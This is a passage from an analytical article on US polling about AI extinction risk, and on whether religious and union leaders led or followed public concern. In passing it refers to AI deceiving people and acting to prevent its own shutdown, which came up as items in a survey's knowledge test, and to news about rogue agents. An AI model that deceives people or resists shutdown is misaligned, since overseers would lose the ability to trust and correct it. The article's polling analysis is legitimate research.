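| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults, by telephone | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

### Being worried and having a priority

In April 2023, the same month as the YouGov poll that found 46% concerned, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in everyday life about the negative effects of AI. It estimated that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all, 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried more than that. Many people who told YouGov they were concerned about the end of the human race evidently didn't think about it much from day to day.

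The extinction statement seems to have changed everyday worry very little at first. Asked the same question in early June, days after the statement, respondents gave almost the same answers as in April. A randomly chosen June respondent had about a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50% would mean no difference.

Later in April 2023, YouGov found that even among possible causes of extinction, at least four concerned more people than AI did. In March 2026, YouGov asked respondents to rate many worries about technology. It found that 41% were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race, but 84% were concerned about the effects of technology on misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. Unions, churches and civil-rights groups have written most about these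 four subjects, so their priorities are close to the public's.

When a Quinnipiac University poll asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* had put the two dangers in the same order. The 33% is probably a better guide than the 73% to how many people put the alignment researchers' fear first, though "harm to humanity" can mean much less than extinction.

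None of these questions measures what people would mention unprompted. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, which runs some of the largest American surveys on AI, told 80,000 Hours that the topic is not "very front of mind" for the general public. On some questions about AI, around a fifth of Pew's respondents choose "not sure".

### Opinion of AI in general

Concern about AI in general rose sharply in 2023 and has hardly changed since. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of U.S. adults who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% through 2026. The increase followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so people were trying the technology for themselves at about the time the two public warnings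 appeared. Annual figures can't separate the effects of the product from those of the warnings.

For Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford, Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 that all used random samples:

| Survey | Adults surveyed | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 1,397 | 19–23 March |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 3,270 | 4–11 May |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 | 16 June–19 July |
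| Pew | 3,488 | 22–28 June |
| Ipsos for ABC News and the *Washington Post* | 2,545 | 9–13 October |

More people were negative than positive about AI in every poll, however the pollster phrased the question, but the size of the gap depended on the answers offered. Pew included a middle answer, which 37% chose, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, 34% said more good and 55% said more harm.

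This comparison is good evidence that the public dislikes AI, but the five questions are not about extinction. Someone who thinks AI is bad for society may be worried about schoolwork. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. A month of news about rogue agents had apparently not changed this view.

Gallup (2026) found a somewhat different trend from Pew's, with attitudes improving for two years and then cooling in 2026, especially among young adults. Neither series shows a surge of public alarm in 2025 that might have pushed religious leaders to sign the superintelligence statement that October.

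### The Future of Life Institute's polls

The Future of Life Institute published two polls of its own to support its texts. The first appeared in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) on 19 October 2025, three days before the superintelligence statement. The research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October.

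The respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI". It mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", but also said that many researchers thought such systems might follow within months or even weeks of expert-level AI. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64% then said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe, including the 30% who chose "never". Another 16% wanted companies to develop it normally or as fast as possible.

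Two-thirds of the respondents (66%) called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. But all six risks on the list scored between 61% and 66%, and the lowest was the transformation of human society and values. People who were thinking hard about the death of everyone would surely have rated it well above social change. Another 23% called extinction a *bad* reason not to develop the technology, and some of them may have meant that extinction is bad. The 66% therefore seems to reflect a general unease about superhuman AI rather than strong support for the extinction warning.

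Bryson Gillette also found that concern rose with knowledge. Among those who knew most about what AI can already do, 79% saw extinction as a good reason, compared with 48% of those who knew least. But the knowledge test included questions about whether AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who believes it can scores higher and has more reason to fear AI, so part of the link comes from how knowledge was measured.

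The second poll tested the principles of the Pro-Human Declaration on 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, about two weeks before the declaration was released. Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reproduces the questions, which include pairs of opposing statements. In the broadest pair, Statement A begins "AI should serve people, not replace them" and also covers human control, the protection of children and families, privacy, and accountability for harm. In Statement B, AI progress should "move fast" and "Markets should decide what works". Voters preferred A by 80% to 10%.

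A parent who cares only about chatbots and children has a reason to choose A, and so does someone who cares only about privacy. Respondents had just answered five narrower pairs, on human control, concentrated power, relationships, freedom and liability. Between 69% and 77% chose the institute's side in those, so the combined statement got more support than any of its parts. Respondents may also have got used to picking A by then.

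An independent pollster got a similar result on oversight without the institute's wording. Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The majority was larger than the institute's even though the question mentioned a drawback of regulation, so the public's wish for rules evidently doesn't depend on the institute's wording.

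Support for stopping AI development varies more with the question asked. In the institute's February poll, 69% agreed with the conditional ban on superintelligence, 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. The institute's question didn't offer slowing down as an option, so people who wanted more caution could express it only by agreeing to a ban. The 39-point gap is not purely an effect of wording, though, because a ban on superintelligence would still allow other powerful systems.

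The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) called the results "a clear mandate for policymakers". They are a mandate for oversight, but weaker evidence for the ban. Almost a quarter of voters were unsure about the ban, compared with 14% for requiring a way to shut AI systems down. This is probably because an off-switch is easier to picture than superintelligence.

### Whether leaders speak for their members

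A national poll cannot show whether Walter Kim represented the views of evangelicals or Randi Weingarten those of teachers. Pollsters have usually highlighted differences by party, age, education or knowledge of AI. One article by the Future of Life Institute mentions religion and occupation, but only in connection with regulation. Support for regulation was 76% among people with blue-collar jobs, and more than a quarter of Jewish respondents were unsure, compared with 15% overall. Neither figure is much evidence of views on extinction, and blue-collar workers are a poor stand-in for union members, many of whom are teachers, nurses or civil servants.

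In YouGov's March 2026 survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. Having worked in the industry made almost no difference to the answers, at least on a question about technology in general.

Union leaders may have been ahead of the public even in worrying about jobs. MarketingProfs reports that 72% of respondents in the YouGov survey from the end of 2024 were not concerned about losing their job or some of their hours because of advances in AI. That figure covers all adults, including retirees and people who had never belonged to a union, and Pew Research Center has since found growing concern about job loss. The American Medical Association's survey was about AI in medical practice, so it does not show whether doctors fear that AI threatens humanity.

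White evangelicals are mostly conservative, and 44% of conservatives are concerned about AI ending the human race, which gives a rough idea of evangelicals' views. Many congregants would probably agree with a pastor who warned of extinction, but they might not be a majority. A direct test would be to ask random samples of churchgoers, union members and doctors YouGov's question and compare their answers with the public's.

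### Who delivers the warning

Campaigners sought out clergy and union leaders partly because they believed people would listen to them. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines in their experiments but not the messenger, so their results don't show whether people respond differently to a pastor than to a physicist.

Bryson Gillette's survey question about whom people trust for guidance on AI safety offers some indirect evidence. Respondents trusted university researchers, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists, while one in five trusted nobody. The firm's summary does not list clergy or union leaders among the top sources, but respondents may not have had the option of choosing them.

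AI executives are poor messengers by this measure. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Landymore's article nevertheless treats the public's fear as a sign that people believe these leaders' warnings that AI could destroy humanity. People may instead fear AI because they distrust those building it. Unions and religious leaders make that argument, which doesn't depend on trusting executives' forecasts.

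People may trust a source without changing their minds because of it. An experiment could test whether the source changes minds by showing everyone the same sentence about extinction and attributing it at random to a scientist, a pastor, a union president or the head of an AI company. Researchers would need to include many churchgoers and union members, because a pastor might persuade a congregation and put off everyone else. They should also ask separately about belief in extinction and support for a ban, since a union president might win support for a ban without making anyone more afraid.

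An experiment comparing two messengers would have to be large. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines had only a modest effect on ratings of existential risk, and the difference between two messengers is likely to be smaller. If individual answers on a five-point scale typically vary by about one point, reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 points would take roughly 1,600 people for each messenger.

### Whether institutions led or followed

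People feared AI before any of the endorsements. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) includes an early survey, apparently from before 2017, in which 44% were worried about AI as an existential threat and 55% were not. The 44% is very close to the 46% YouGov found in April 2023.

| Period | American opinion | Institutions and their leaders |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2023 | 46% concerned about AI ending the human race | The Elders call AI an existential threat; Southern Baptists pass a resolution without mentioning extinction |
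| October–November 2023 | 43% | Union federations describe existential risks as remote |
| November 2024–January 2025 | 36% | The Vatican publishes *Antiqua et Nova* |
| October 2025 | Concern higher than in March | Religious leaders personally sign the superintelligence statement |
| March 2026 | 41% concerned about any technology ending the human race | Two unions sign the Pro-Human Declaration |
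| September 2026 | 73% concerned about a threat to human survival | Physicians for AI Safety appeals to doctors |

The institutions do not seem to have followed the polls closely. The union federations dismissed existential risks as remote when more than four in ten Americans were concerned about them. The Vatican departments asked for serious attention to the danger soon after YouGov recorded its lowest figure. But these polls cover only the United States, while the Vatican departments were writing for Catholics worldwide, and the Elders and the TUC work mainly in other countries.

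There is also little sign that the institutions led public opinion. Concern among liberals had risen by September 2026, after the unions signed the declaration, but the declaration does not mention extinction, and few people decide what to fear based on who signed a declaration. By then AI systems had become far more capable, and former employees of AI companies had just given their own warnings. Either development could have alarmed both union officers and the public without one group persuading the other.

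The order of dates can mislead in other ways. An institution may spend months on a decision before announcing it, so a poll taken shortly before the announcement may have come too late to affect the decision. Polls can also influence institutions indirectly, through campaigners and the press. The Future of Life Institute published polls to show that its demands were popular, and a church leader who saw them might have felt safer about signing. *Americans’ Approval of Artificial Intelligence Is Plummeting* (2026), published in June by the Christian news site The Washington Stand, reported chief executives' predictions that AI could destroy humanity alongside Pew's findings on public opinion.

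To find out whether an endorsement changes minds, researchers would have to interview the same people before and after it. They could compare members of a union that is about to sign a warning with members of a similar union that is not. If concern rose equally in both groups, the news would probably be the cause. A rise only in the first group would be good evidence that the union's leaders had influenced their members.
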